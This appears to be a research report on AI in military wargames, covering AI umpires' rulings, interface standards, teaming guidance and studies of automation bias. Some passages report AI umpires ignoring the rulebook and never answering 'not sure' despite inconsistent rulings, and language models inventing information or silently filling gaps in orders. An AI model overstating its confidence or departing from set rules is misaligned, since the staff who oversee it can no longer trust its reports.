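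Rewinding is harder in a ten-day game with a human opponent. If Blue goes back to Tuesday knowing what Red did on Wednesday, Red can no longer surprise it, and hundreds of people lose a day's work. Analysts could run the alternatives separately and withhold the results from the players until the game ends.

The US Air Force has used a similar combination in a longer game. More than 150 people took part in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026, according to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. They completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of war. They used WarMatrix, which connects planning tools to simulations, including AFSIM, and logs decisions and results. MAGE, which Global 21 tried out, is WarMatrix's language-model component.

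The U.S. Air Force briefing *WarMatrix* says the system it describes cut the time needed to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. It says a traditional wargame takes 12 to 18 months, so a cut of that size to the whole process would leave about two and a half to five and a half months. The briefing doesn't explain how the saving was measured, and faster preparation isn't evidence of better rulings.

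### Ruling the same way twice

Consistency is the other main argument for automation, and it matters most when a game affects careers. The US Department of War plans to use wargames to assess senior officers, and PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 24 November 2026* (2026) quotes Thomas Nagle's view that such a test must give the same grade for the same performance, whoever does the grading. Nagle thinks testing on this scale will need AI whose feedback people can trust. Consistency also matters in a ten-day game, where a tired night umpire might rule differently from a colleague on the day shift.

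Ordinary software with fixed inputs and fixed random numbers gives the same answer every time, but a language model may not. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much this variation affects rulings by having AI umpires rule again on 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. The study kept the original die rolls, so only the umpire's ruling could change an outcome.

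In these games, players state their own chance of success and list the points for and against. The rulebook turns the stated chance into a target for a 20-sided die:

target = (100 − stated percentage) ÷ 5 + 1, rounded to a whole number

It then adds the number of points in favour to the roll and subtracts the number against, up to three either way. A player who claims 60% gets a target of 9. In Epstein's example, the player rolled 10, had a bonus of 2, and succeeded with 12. An AI umpire that ignored the rulebook set the target at 12 with no bonus, and the same roll failed.

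Epstein then had two AI models, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on the same actions more than once:

| Who set the target | Outcomes that changed when the same umpire ruled again |
|---|---|
| The rulebook | None |
| An AI umpire adjusting the rulebook's target | 2.9% (Opus 5) and 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| An AI umpire deciding freely | 15.9% (Opus 5) and 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In each 42-action game, re-running a free AI umpire would change the results of about six or seven actions, compared with one to three for an umpire that starts from the rules. Switching from one AI model to the other changed only about 3 percentage points more of the results than re-running the same model. The choice of method therefore affected consistency more than the choice of model, though nine games from one scenario is a small sample.

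Perfectly consistent rulings can still be unfair. The rulebook relied on the players' own claims, so a player who claimed 90% for the action in the example would have had a 95% chance of success after the bonus. Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, and no human umpires ruled on the same actions, so his results can't show whether AI umpires are more accurate or even more consistent than people.

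A game's overall success rate is a poor check on its umpires. A panel of four AI models changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes rose by only eight, so a game director who looked only at the total would have noticed little.

Having people check the rulings that the AI was unsure about would have caught nothing in this experiment. The panel members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and their stated confidence never fell below 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement within the panel was no better as a warning, because the panel departed from the rulebook about as often when its members broadly agreed as when they were far apart.

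Control staff could instead check the rulings that their conclusions depend on. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed every time Epstein re-ran an AI umpire. Another finding, which rested on 190 rulings, held in all nine games on every umpire's first run, and a second run overturned it in only one game. Staff can count the rulings behind a finding from the game's log, whether their umpires are people or machines.

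### Can technology ruin a wargame?

Two of the three people who wrote about Global 21 had earlier made the best-known case for caution. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, argue as follows:

1. A wargame exists to study how people decide when they face an opponent and don't know everything. It can't predict who would win a war.
2. More precise battle results usually add little to that purpose.
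3. Models of future wars rest on guesses about untested weapons and the enemy's behaviour, and these guesses compound over thousands of ships and aircraft and several days of fighting.
4. People argue with an umpire, but they often accept a computer's answer without question.
5. Players therefore learn to beat the model, and may take the wrong lessons into a real war.

If the software always makes Red withdraw after losing two ships, Blue's players may notice by the third day and plan everything around sinking two ships, even though a human Red commander might fight on. This problem gets worse in a long game because players have more time to learn the pattern.

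Compton and colleagues accept several uses of technology but object to letting a model replace judgement. In their view, experts can simulate likely fights before the game and give umpires a table of probable results. Models can also work out which sensors detect which forces, because that depends mostly on physics. After the game, AI can sort through notes and surveys.

Human umpires can be as opaque as software. Halldale's *Wired for War (#Not)* asks what criteria an umpire uses to decide that a missile hit an imaginary frigate. It also recalls Japan's wargames before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which an American counterattack sank a Japanese aircraft carrier and a senior officer overruled the result. This is a good objection to the idea that people's reasoning is always open to debate. But the main problem in that game was the officer's rank, and a senior officer can overrule a computer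 too. Software would help mainly by recording the original result, who changed it and why.

The third premise has a similar weakness, because umpires also have to guess how untested weapons will work. They may be less consistent than a model, and they rarely write their guesses down. A model could be more transparent than an umpire if the staff can see its assumptions and change them during the game, but Compton and colleagues are right if the assumptions are in code that nobody in the room understands. The disagreement is therefore partly about who is on the staff, and Global 21 showed how hard it is to find people who understand both the model and the war.

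In Global 21, they used Virtual Wizard for detection, one of the uses they had recommended, and they say it made the results more accurate. They still hold the same general principle, and now advise using detailed models only when a game's research questions depend on results that human umpires can't credibly produce. They don't report what human umpires would have ruled for the same ships, so it's unclear how often the extra detail changed a result.

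A compromise is to have AI draft rulings and a person make the final decisions. James Moorhouse, a wargame designer, argues in Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) that AI's draft rulings are often decent, but that when a senior player objects in front of everyone, someone with enough standing has to decide and defend the decision. He also points out that checking AI output is new work, because it sounds right even when it is wrong. An umpire who has to approve 50 rulings in an hour has 72 seconds for each, and may approve most of them without much thought.

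### An ammunition ship moves on day 2

The analysts' task is harder to automate than detection, because the importance of an event can change after it is over. Suppose each day of the invented game counts as one turn:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Blue moves its only ammunition ship 600 miles south, away from a possible submarine |
| 3 | Blue's destroyers shoot down a large air raid and use two-thirds of their missiles |
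| 4 | Red sends cheap drones, and the destroyers use most of the missiles they have left |
| 5 | The destroyers leave the strait to reload, and Red lands its troops |

An AI summary written on day 2 would probably leave out the ammunition ship, or rank it below every ship that had fought, which would be reasonable at the time. But if analysts on day 5 work from the daily summaries, they would read about two successful air defences followed by a sudden retreat, and might wrongly conclude that Blue's commander lost their nerve.

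Analysts therefore need to keep the full record and rank its entries again after each turn, working backwards from the largest results. The destroyers, for example, left because they were short of missiles and couldn't reload nearby. The ammunition ship was 40 hours away at 15 knots because the logistics officer had moved it at 09:40 on day 2, and the record includes the officer's reason. Software can follow these links if every entry uses the same name for the ship. If the ship is "BLUE-SUPPLY-02" in the order and "the ammo ship" in the day 5 notes, the software may not connect the two entries.

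Loading five days of notes into a language model and asking it which events mattered is riskier. Another article in War on the Rocks warns that AI tools make up information, particularly over long contexts, while sounding highly confident. A model could easily produce a neat story that attributes the retreat to the wrong early event.

People do this too, since almost any early event can look important once they know the ending. Blue may have moved a dozen other supply ships that week with no effect on the battle. One test is to rerun the simulation from day 2 many times, both with and without the ammunition ship's move. If Blue keeps the strait in 60 out of 100 runs when the ship stays and 35 out of 100 when it moves, the move probably mattered.

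That test assumes that Red would have acted the same way in either case, but Red may have sent the drones because a scout saw the ammunition ship leave. Epstein kept the players' actions fixed for a related reason. Players who face different results make different choices, and nobody can then tell what caused the later outcomes. The analysts need to ask Red's commander why Red sent the drones, preferably on day 4, before the commander knows how well the decision worked.

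They should also check how many rulings the story depends on. If an umpire could reasonably have ruled that the day 3 raid used only half the missiles, the destroyers might have stayed, and the ammunition ship would not have mattered.

Software following a simple rule could have given some warning on day 2. It would list every change to anything a side has only one of, such as its only ammunition ship, and analysts would review the list daily. Most entries would turn out not to matter, but the list would be short. The control staff would have to keep it from the players, because telling Blue's players that the ship was on it would change the game.

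In a fair test of a tool like MAGE, researchers would save the tool's list of findings and the analysts' separate list at the end of each day. After the game, experts could judge which findings had mattered, without knowing which list each came from. The saved lists would show whether the ammunition ship appeared on day 2, on day 5 or not at all, and how many unimportant events each list contained.

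## Standards for the interface between machines and people

The staff of a single game can agree on one name for each ship. But the simulation, the map and the planning aid often come from different companies or countries, and then somebody has to write the agreement down beforehand as a standard.

Interface standards cover data exchange between simulations, the form of orders and reports, map symbols, and the design of displays and controls. They deal mostly with format, so a planning aid can comply with all of them and still work poorly with people. Advice on human-machine teamwork is in separate, voluntary guides.

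Most of the evidence below, including one trial at a military exercise, comes from standards bodies and from engineers who use their work. None of it measures whether players in a long wargame do better because of a standard.

### What each standard fixes

| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS) | The layout of messages about each ship, aircraft or vehicle | How each simulator models the ship | 2012; version 8 in preparation |
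| High Level Architecture (HLA) | How programs join a shared simulation and exchange data | What the data mean | HLA 4, 2025 |
| C2SIM | The content and structure of orders and reports | How messages travel, and how a simulation carries out an order | 2020 |
| MIL-STD-2525 (US) and APP-6 (NATO) | The shape, colour and labels of map symbols | Which contacts to draw and when to remove them | Edition E of each |
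| MIL-STD-1472 (US) | Legibility, alarms, and the size and spacing of controls | Whether the machine's advice is any good | Edition H, 2020 |

DIS grew out of a 1980s US project that linked training simulators (Call and Murray, 2024, *Top 10 DIS V8 Improvements*). Each simulator sends short messages that give, for example, a ship's position and direction. A message for every small movement would flood the network, so the receiving programs estimate the ship's current position from its last reported motion, a method called dead reckoning. The sender corrects them when the estimate drifts too far. The movement a player sees on the map is therefore partly estimated, though the estimate is normally close.

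HLA, which is more general, lets programs join a shared simulation, called a federation, and exchange the kinds of data listed in an object model. The standard for these models, IEEE (2025), fixes their "format and syntax (but not content)", so two programs can both comply with HLA and have no data in common. The UK Defence Modelling & Simulation Office's *Defence Modelling & Simulation (M&S) Standards Profile* (2025), which lists the standards British defence projects should use, warns that the members of a federation still have to agree on what their data represent.

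NATO M&S COE's *2025 Annual Review* (2026) describes how the centre, in Rome, used HLA to link its wargaming platform, WISDOM, to two battle simulations and added models of chemical and radiation hazards. The battle simulations had to comply with HLA and handle a NATO object model for such hazards. The centre also had to choose a product to connect the programs. It picked the one its likely partners used most, to avoid errors caused by differences between products.

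The current version of each standard is harder to identify than the table suggests. The main DIS standard, IEEE (2012), lost its active status in March 2023 because nobody had revised it within ten years. Its companion on communications, IEEE (2015), followed in March 2026. The page for the companion's revision, IEEE's *Standard for Distributed Interactive Simulation (DIS)*, lists no active standard in the family. The UK list of October 2025 still marks DIS as current. It also requires the 2010 edition of HLA, although IEEE had published the new edition in May 2025. A designer who hears that a product "supports HLA" should ask which edition and object model it supports.

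C2SIM lets a headquarters send orders to a simulation from its own command software. The *C2SIM Specification* from the Dutch research organisation TNO explains that the standard specifies the "what" and leaves the "how" to each system. Messages are in XML, a text format with labelled fields, and software can check them against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and values.

C2SIM replaced two earlier standards, one for describing the starting situation and one for orders and reports. Pullen and Corona report that a NATO group could get the two to work together but concluded that harmonising them properly needed a new standard. The German research organisation Fraunhofer (2019) expected extensions of C2SIM for land, air and maritime operations. The UK list includes only the land extension, so a naval game may need some vocabulary of its own.

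The two symbol standards give friendly, hostile, neutral and unknown units different colours and outlines, so that an officer from one country can read another's map. Symbols can still be hard to tell apart at a small size, and the students in the Army map experiment often missed a change from one vehicle symbol to another. MIL-STD-1472 covers the physical side of the interface, such as whether people can read the text and press the right button.

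### One order, from keyboard to map

It is 08:20 on the second day of the invented game, and Blue's commander has chosen the frigate plan. The commander types: "Frigate 2, escort the destroyers through the strait from 10:00. Keep out of neutral waters unless they come under attack." Software turns this into a structured message, which might look like this in a simplified format:

| Field | Entry |
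|---|---|
| Unit | BLUE-FRIGATE-02 |
| Task | Escort |
| Units escorted | BLUE-DESTROYER-01 to 03 |
| Start | Day 2, 10:00 |
| Area | The strait |
| Forbidden area | Neutral waters |

The exception is lost because this format has a field for forbidden areas but none for conditions. A comment field could hold the missing words, but the simulation would probably ignore it.

Next, a server receives the message. According to OpenC2SIM, the server in the C2SIM reference software uses the schema to identify the message's type and can forward the message to several destinations. A schema check would reject an order with no start time if the schema required one, but it can't detect the missing exception, because the message is complete without it.

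The simulation then has to turn "escort" into movements. The order doesn't specify how far ahead of the destroyers the frigate should sail, so the simulation uses a preset distance. *Lessons Learned Implementing the C2Sim Standard* describes this problem in a 2019 trial, in which engineers from the US Army's Redstone Test Center connected command devices to an Army simulation, OneSAF, at a multinational exercise. The link reduced the need for people to operate the simulation by hand. But the engineers had to set many of the simulation's inputs in the code, where the person giving the orders could not change them. They were using a draft of C2SIM and asked for more fields in its messages.

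Suppose a frigate's sonar can place a possible submarine only within an ellipse six nautical miles long and two wide, but the report has room for just one latitude and one longitude. The report will make the position look more precise than it is. *Using LVC Technology for the Military Planning Process* (McDowell and Lee, 2019) describes the same problem with some methods of locating radio transmissions. Intelligence may give a specific location when the method has only narrowed it to an ellipse, and a mobile enemy may have left before the report arrives.

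The map now shows a red symbol at one exact point, where it will stay unless someone updates it. By 11:10, a submarine moving at 8 knots could have gone four miles in any direction and be anywhere in an area about 14 miles by 10. Dead reckoning might make the display more misleading, because the symbol would move steadily along the last known course and look like a live track.

A program that confuses reports with the things they describe may also draw two submarines when the sonar sends two reports about one. Manzoor, Ceusters and Smith criticised the Joint Battle Management Language, a forerunner of C2SIM, because some of its labels stood for real things and others only organised the message, with no formal way to tell them apart. They proposed adding an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. C2SIM now has one, but engineers still need rules for deciding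 when two reports describe the same vessel.

### Adding a language model to the translation

Without a language model, the commander or a trained operator has to fill in the fields. A model can accept the typed sentence, work out which ships "the destroyers" are and ask what counts as an attack. It can also fill gaps without asking. If the commander had left out the start time, the model might enter 10:00, the time in the plan, or 08:20, the time the order arrived, and either would pass the schema check.

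Reading the coded order back to the commander would catch such errors, as it would in GenWar, but only if the wording comes from the structured message alone. A language model that still has access to the commander's sentence may repeat "unless they come under attack", even though that exception is missing from the message. Ordinary software that turns the fields back into English would produce "Frigate 2 must not enter neutral waters", and the commander could object.

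The read-back should also mark every value that the model supplied. Checking 40 orders a day in full would take 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, so a commander will want to look at the marked values first. The NATO trial described earlier found that AI followed structured rules better than prose ones, but structure helps only with the parts of an order that have a field in the format. The software should pass any other part to an umpire.

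Before a game, the staff could test how well the software translates orders for the simulation. They would write 50 orders with known conditions, exceptions and time limits, send them through the software, and count how many of those details reach the simulation. They should include some deliberately vague orders to check that the software asks for clarification.

### Guidance on teamwork

Three documents deal with how the machine should behave once the data arrive. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published its *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* in 2018. It helps engineers turn broad aims into written requirements. Those aims include making a machine observable, so people can see what it is doing; predictable, so they can anticipate what it will do next; and directable, so they can change what it does.

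The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), written by a committee chaired by Mica Endsley, who devised the three-level model of situation awareness, distinguishes transparency from explanation. Transparency lets people understand what an AI system is doing now, while explanation gives the reasons for something it has already done. A watch officer mainly needs transparency during a battle. The report is largely a research agenda and offers designers more open questions than rules.

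*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, December 2025) is the newest guidance and gives fourteen rules of thumb drawn from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried an early version on five designs, then thirteen others each used a revised version to score two technologies from 1 to 5. The practitioners' comments improved the wording. Jalaeian and colleagues did not test whether machines that follow the rules work better with people, and they say the rules still need empirical testing.

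One rule is that machines should interrupt and influence people as little as the job allows. Jalaeian and colleagues rank a machine's possible actions from least to most assertive: doing nothing, displaying, highlighting, recommending, interrupting, blocking the user's work and taking over. They put filtering at the same level as recommending, because removing "irrelevant" data involves a judgement about relevance. On this scale, a morning change list that omits routine turns is more assertive than a map that highlights every change.

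Another rule is that the interface should always show the machine's mode and the conditions for changing it. If Blue's aid switches at 20:00 from acting only with approval to acting unless vetoed, a watch officer who misses the change may put off a decision and find the submarine already moving.

A game designer could turn this guidance into checks like these:

| Requirement | Check | Sign of failure |
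|---|---|---|
| Observable | Pause at a random moment, hide the screen, and ask the watch officer what the aid is doing and in which mode | The answers don't match the aid's log |
| Predictable | Show players 20 saved situations and ask what the aid will do next, then run it | They do no better than people who have never used it |
| Directable | Tell the aid to stop halfway through a task and do something else | It is slow to obey, or later returns to the old task |
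| Possible to do without | Have the watch do the aid's job for an hour at the pace of a battle | They can't keep up |
| Open about its errors | Disconnect one data source without telling the players | The screen looks the same as before |

The fourth check follows from a warning that people may be too busy to control the automation they are responsible for. An override button is little use to an officer who has no time to press it, and it can fail even when pressed. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought it, in two crashes that killed 346 people.

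The fifth check is the hardest to pass because a machine usually can't detect that its picture of the world is false. The guidance is to show the machine's interpretation beside the underlying data. For example, if the aid treats Blue's supply ship as in port, the display could also show the ship's last report, from 19:00, when it was still at sea.

These checks take little effort, but small samples limit what they can establish. If a player predicts 16 of 20 actions correctly, the score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Staff can reasonably use such a result to find and fix confusing behaviour, but they shouldn't advertise the aid as "80% predictable". Passing also doesn't prove that players will reject bad advice; testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

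### Confidence, sources, age, coverage and authority

A player who sees the red symbol at 11:10 might ask how much confidence the software assigns to it, where the report came from, how old it is, which areas nobody is watching, and what the aid is allowed to do in response. Existing standards cover parts of this, but none of those discussed here requires a machine to provide all five pieces of information about its own advice.

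| Question | Nearest existing provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How sure is it? | Map symbols have an optional label that rates a report's source from A to F and its content from 1 to 6 | A rating of the machine's own conclusions |
| What is the source? | Messages can identify their sender | The original reports, if the sender merged several |
| How old is it? | DIS messages carry a time, and map symbols have an optional label for one | A duty to show the player when data are old |
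| What is nobody watching? | Jalaeian and colleagues advise showing which data people and the machine each lack | Any binding rule |
| Who has authority? | HLA 4 can control which programs join a federation | Which decisions a program may make after it joins |

None of the 39 entries on the UK list mentions a machine's confidence or its authority to act, which is unsurprising because the list covers simulation rather than decision aids. A wargame designer therefore can't address either one just by complying with the list.

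HLA 4 lets organisers require a password or certificate from any program that tries to join a game. *Security in Simulation*, from the software company Pitch Technologies, explains that the previous edition had no standard way to control which programs could take part. Halldale's *Major Upgrade Released for Simulation Connectivity Tool* reports that Pitch has released software with the new feature. This can keep an unknown program out of the game, but it doesn't settle whether Blue's planning aid, once admitted, may move a submarine without a person's approval.

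The age of data will also become harder to show. In version 8 of DIS, a simulator could send a ship's position every five seconds and its heat signature every 30. Two systems could update different parts of the same ship's record, which receivers would then combine. A single "last updated" time or "source" for the whole record would be wrong for some of the data.

*Representation of Uncertainty and Confidence in the Presence Information Data Format Location* (Thomson and Winterbottom, 2015), a civilian internet standard for location data, addresses part of the confidence problem by separating uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty is the size of the area where something may be, and confidence is the probability that it is inside that area. "Within three miles, with 95% confidence" gives both values, which a label such as "confidence: high" leaves out. The same method would suit the submarine's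 location, but it can't express how likely a plan is to work.

A shared definition matters more when several aids feed one display. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), by US Army and government researchers, calls for wargame interfaces that show risks and rewards under uncertainty and take in information from other nations' decision aids. If one country's "80%" is a measured success rate and another's is a rough estimate from a language model, showing them side by side will mislead the commander.

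Requiring an aid to state its confidence as a number won't make the number meaningful. Epstein's panel of AI umpires never answered "not sure". In a wargame, the aid's numbers can be checked because the simulation holds the true position of every ship. If an aid marks 50 contacts as 80% likely to be submarines, about 40 should turn out to be submarines. Control staff could check this each night and correct the aid's figures, provided that the correction doesn't reveal where Red's ships are.

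The UK list includes a template for recording agreements about how a group of linked simulations will work. The staff could add rules for all five questions to it without waiting for a new standard. At 11:10, Blue's display might then read: "Possible submarine, 80%, within a 14-by-10-mile area. Frigate 2 sonar, 10:40. No sonar cover west of the strait since 09:15. Aid may alert but not move ships."

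### Fixing the rules early

The main argument for common rules is that linked systems are useless if they can't interpret each other's data, and private solutions are expensive to reconcile. For example, DIS was designed for the mechanically turned radars of the 1990s, so two US organisations each invented messages for newer, electronically steered ones, and the two sets conflicted. Too much choice within a standard can cause similar problems. Of the eight dead-reckoning formulas DIS offered, one group predicted the movement of turning ships and aircraft better, but people rarely used it, partly because some simulators in any exercise might not support it.

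Version 8 allows one method, which picks the formula to suit the movement. In Call and Murray's tests, it needed 18% fewer messages on average than a common older formula, and 60% fewer for an aircraft flying in a constant circle. These reductions depend on every simulator making the same change.

The history of DIS also supports the case against fixing rules early. Updates to the main standard have taken more than ten years. The 2012 edition put new information into unused space in existing messages to remain compatible with older software. Version 8 drops this compatibility, so users will have to make major software changes or run a program that translates between old and new. The UK office accepts that recommended standards may reduce what a system can do, but thinks the gains from reuse may outweigh this.

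The danger of setting a standard too early is greater for displays, because researchers know less about what works. If a standards committee had required the CHEX change table on all naval displays after its perfect score in 2005, the rule might have been in hundreds of contracts by the time the frigate experiments showed that such a table could do harm.

Standardising the data first and the displays later would be safer. The UK office prefers standards that developers have prototyped and tested before adoption, and that let users check compliance objectively. A rule that every contact must carry its source and time of observation could meet both criteria soon, but a rule like Jalaeian and colleagues' that people should be able to shift "fluidly" between perspectives could not. If the source and time are in the data, one designer can print them beside the symbol, another can hide them until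 the player asks, and researchers can compare the two displays.

Version 8 of DIS leaves room for change by giving each message a fixed core followed by optional records. A separate document defines these records, and a committee expects to update them every year. Confidence could be an optional record until somebody has shown that the numbers match how often the machines are right. Source and time should be compulsory from the start, because suppliers may leave optional fields empty.

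Displays will still need some common rules, since players who change seats or join days into the game can't learn a new screen each time. The UK office lets a project depart from a listed standard if it obtains a waiver and explains why the departure is good value. A wargame organiser could grant similar waivers for displays if the designer tests the new display against the standard one and publishes the result.

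## Evidence on relying too much on the machine

A watch officer may read only the recommendation, even when the display shows the source, age and confidence of every contact. Another officer may ignore an aid that is nearly always right. Researchers have measured both mistakes, first with cockpit automation in the 1990s and more recently with AI tools for identifying targets.

These studies used laboratory tasks with students and pilots, and survey experiments with cadets, soldiers and senior officers. The laboratory tasks took an hour or two and the surveys took much less time. None was a wargame.

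### When trust is justified

People can rely too much on a machine by giving it more weight than the evidence supports (automation bias) or by checking it less often than its error rate warrants (complacency). Both mean relying on the machine more than people had reason to at the time, so a bad result doesn't prove either one.

Suppose Blue's planning aid shows the southern port as clear of mines, the watch officer sends a supply ship in, and the ship hits a mine. The officer's trust was justified if the aid had an excellent record and nothing else suggested mines. It was automation bias if a patrol boat had reported mines and the officer believed the aid anyway without good reason. It was complacency if the aid made several mistakes a day and the officer had stopped checking it, and it would have been complacency even if the port had been clear.

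A check that always finds the error is worth making if:

chance of an error × harm from an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose checking a recommendation takes one minute and an uncaught error wastes three hours. If the automated aid is wrong 2% of the time, each check saves 3.6 minutes on average, so an officer who skips it is complacent. If the aid is wrong 0.2% of the time, each check saves only about 22 seconds, so skipping it is sensible. An observer who sees an officer accept ten recommendations in a row can't tell whether the officer is complacent without knowing the aid's error rate.

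Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice. People also miss things when they work without a machine, so researchers need a comparison group without one to show that the machine caused an omission.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than the alternative. One person can show both, for instance by dismissing the aid's plans while never doubting its map.

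### Missing what the machine misses

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed either low or high for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

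After about 20 minutes, people whose system performed at a constant level were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. For some of them, that level was poor, so an excellent record is probably not the only thing that makes people stop watching.

People whose only task was to monitor the system caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. "Complacency" is therefore a debatable name for the result. A person who looks away from the monitor to steer the aircraft may be using limited time sensibly, because each check interrupts other work.

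The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured omission and commission errors together in research for NASA published in 1999. As Skitka reports in *Automation*, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and reset gauges that went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

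Of the 100 events, the aid stayed silent about six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 with no alert | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

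On average, these students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94% reliable. People can therefore underrate a machine and still follow it when they should not, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do.

Skitka suggests that people may make commission errors because they never look at the gauge that contradicts the advice, or because they see it and give it too little weight. The frigate experiments used an eye tracker to distinguish two similar kinds of miss, but the students in this experiment did not wear one. The reason for the error matters to a designer because moving the gauge next to the advice helps only people who weren't looking at it.

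The aid still improved the overall score. With it, the students responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 routine events and about six fewer of the 12 events where it failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a routine mistake, the aid would have left the students worse off. This figure is rough, because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. In a wargame, overlooking an event that the aid missed could easily do much more harm than a routine mistake, for example if it led to the loss of a destroyer.

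### Information and recommendations

The students' aid announced events and also told them what to do, so the experiment can't show how much harm each part did. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared the two kinds of help in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people matched friendly units to enemy targets. In some conditions the software only organised the information they needed, and in others it also helped them choose.

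Help with information and help with choosing both made decisions faster when the software was right. When a fairly reliable version made a mistake, people who had help with choosing lost more accuracy than people who had only information, probably because the latter still had to compare the options and may have noticed the wrong entry while comparing. When a less reliable version made a mistake, both kinds of help reduced accuracy.

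In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern across 18 experiments. With more automation, people did better at routine work and generally found it easier, but they had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely to appear when a machine went from interpreting information to choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues summarised the experiments mainly by whether each effect was statistically significant, so their analysis is better evidence of where the problem starts than of how large it is.

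Blue's planning aid crosses this line when it recommends a plan, such as "send the frigate", instead of listing the delay and risk of each one. Recommendations may still be useful. Skitka's students gained more from their aid than they lost, and a staff with 40 decisions to make before noon might as well. But the staff would probably be slower to notice a wrong speed for the frigate if the aid had already recommended a plan.

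### Cadets and the public

Soldiers might resist bad advice better than students do. The most direct test is a pair of experiments that used the same task with different people. Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and judged from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after hearing an adviser's opinion. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right in about half of the rounds, regardless of the description.

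Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident.

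The upper end of that curve is uncertain because very few members of the public know much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered both of the survey's factual questions about it. A wargame's players could include many people near the middle of the curve, who use AI tools every day but have little idea how the planning aid works.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft's features themselves, and counted an error of commission when someone switched to the AI's wrong answer.

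Cadets made this error in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made the error. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing (8.5% and 4.6% of the time). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. It is sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser, but here the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. Players in a wargame may respond in the same way to whatever the control staff tell them about an aid on the first morning.

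Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%. People who do little better than a coin toss have good reason to take advice, even if it turns out to be wrong. Practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

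The AI in these experiments only labelled an aircraft as friendly or hostile, whereas a language model can add several paragraphs of reasons. Officers could spot a mistake in those reasons, such as a submarine travelling at 60 knots, but the reasons could also make a bad plan sound well considered. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to give officers the same recommendations, some right and some wrong, with and without the reasons.

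### Relying too little

Kahn and colleagues describe a real case of the opposite mistake, trusting the machine too little. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

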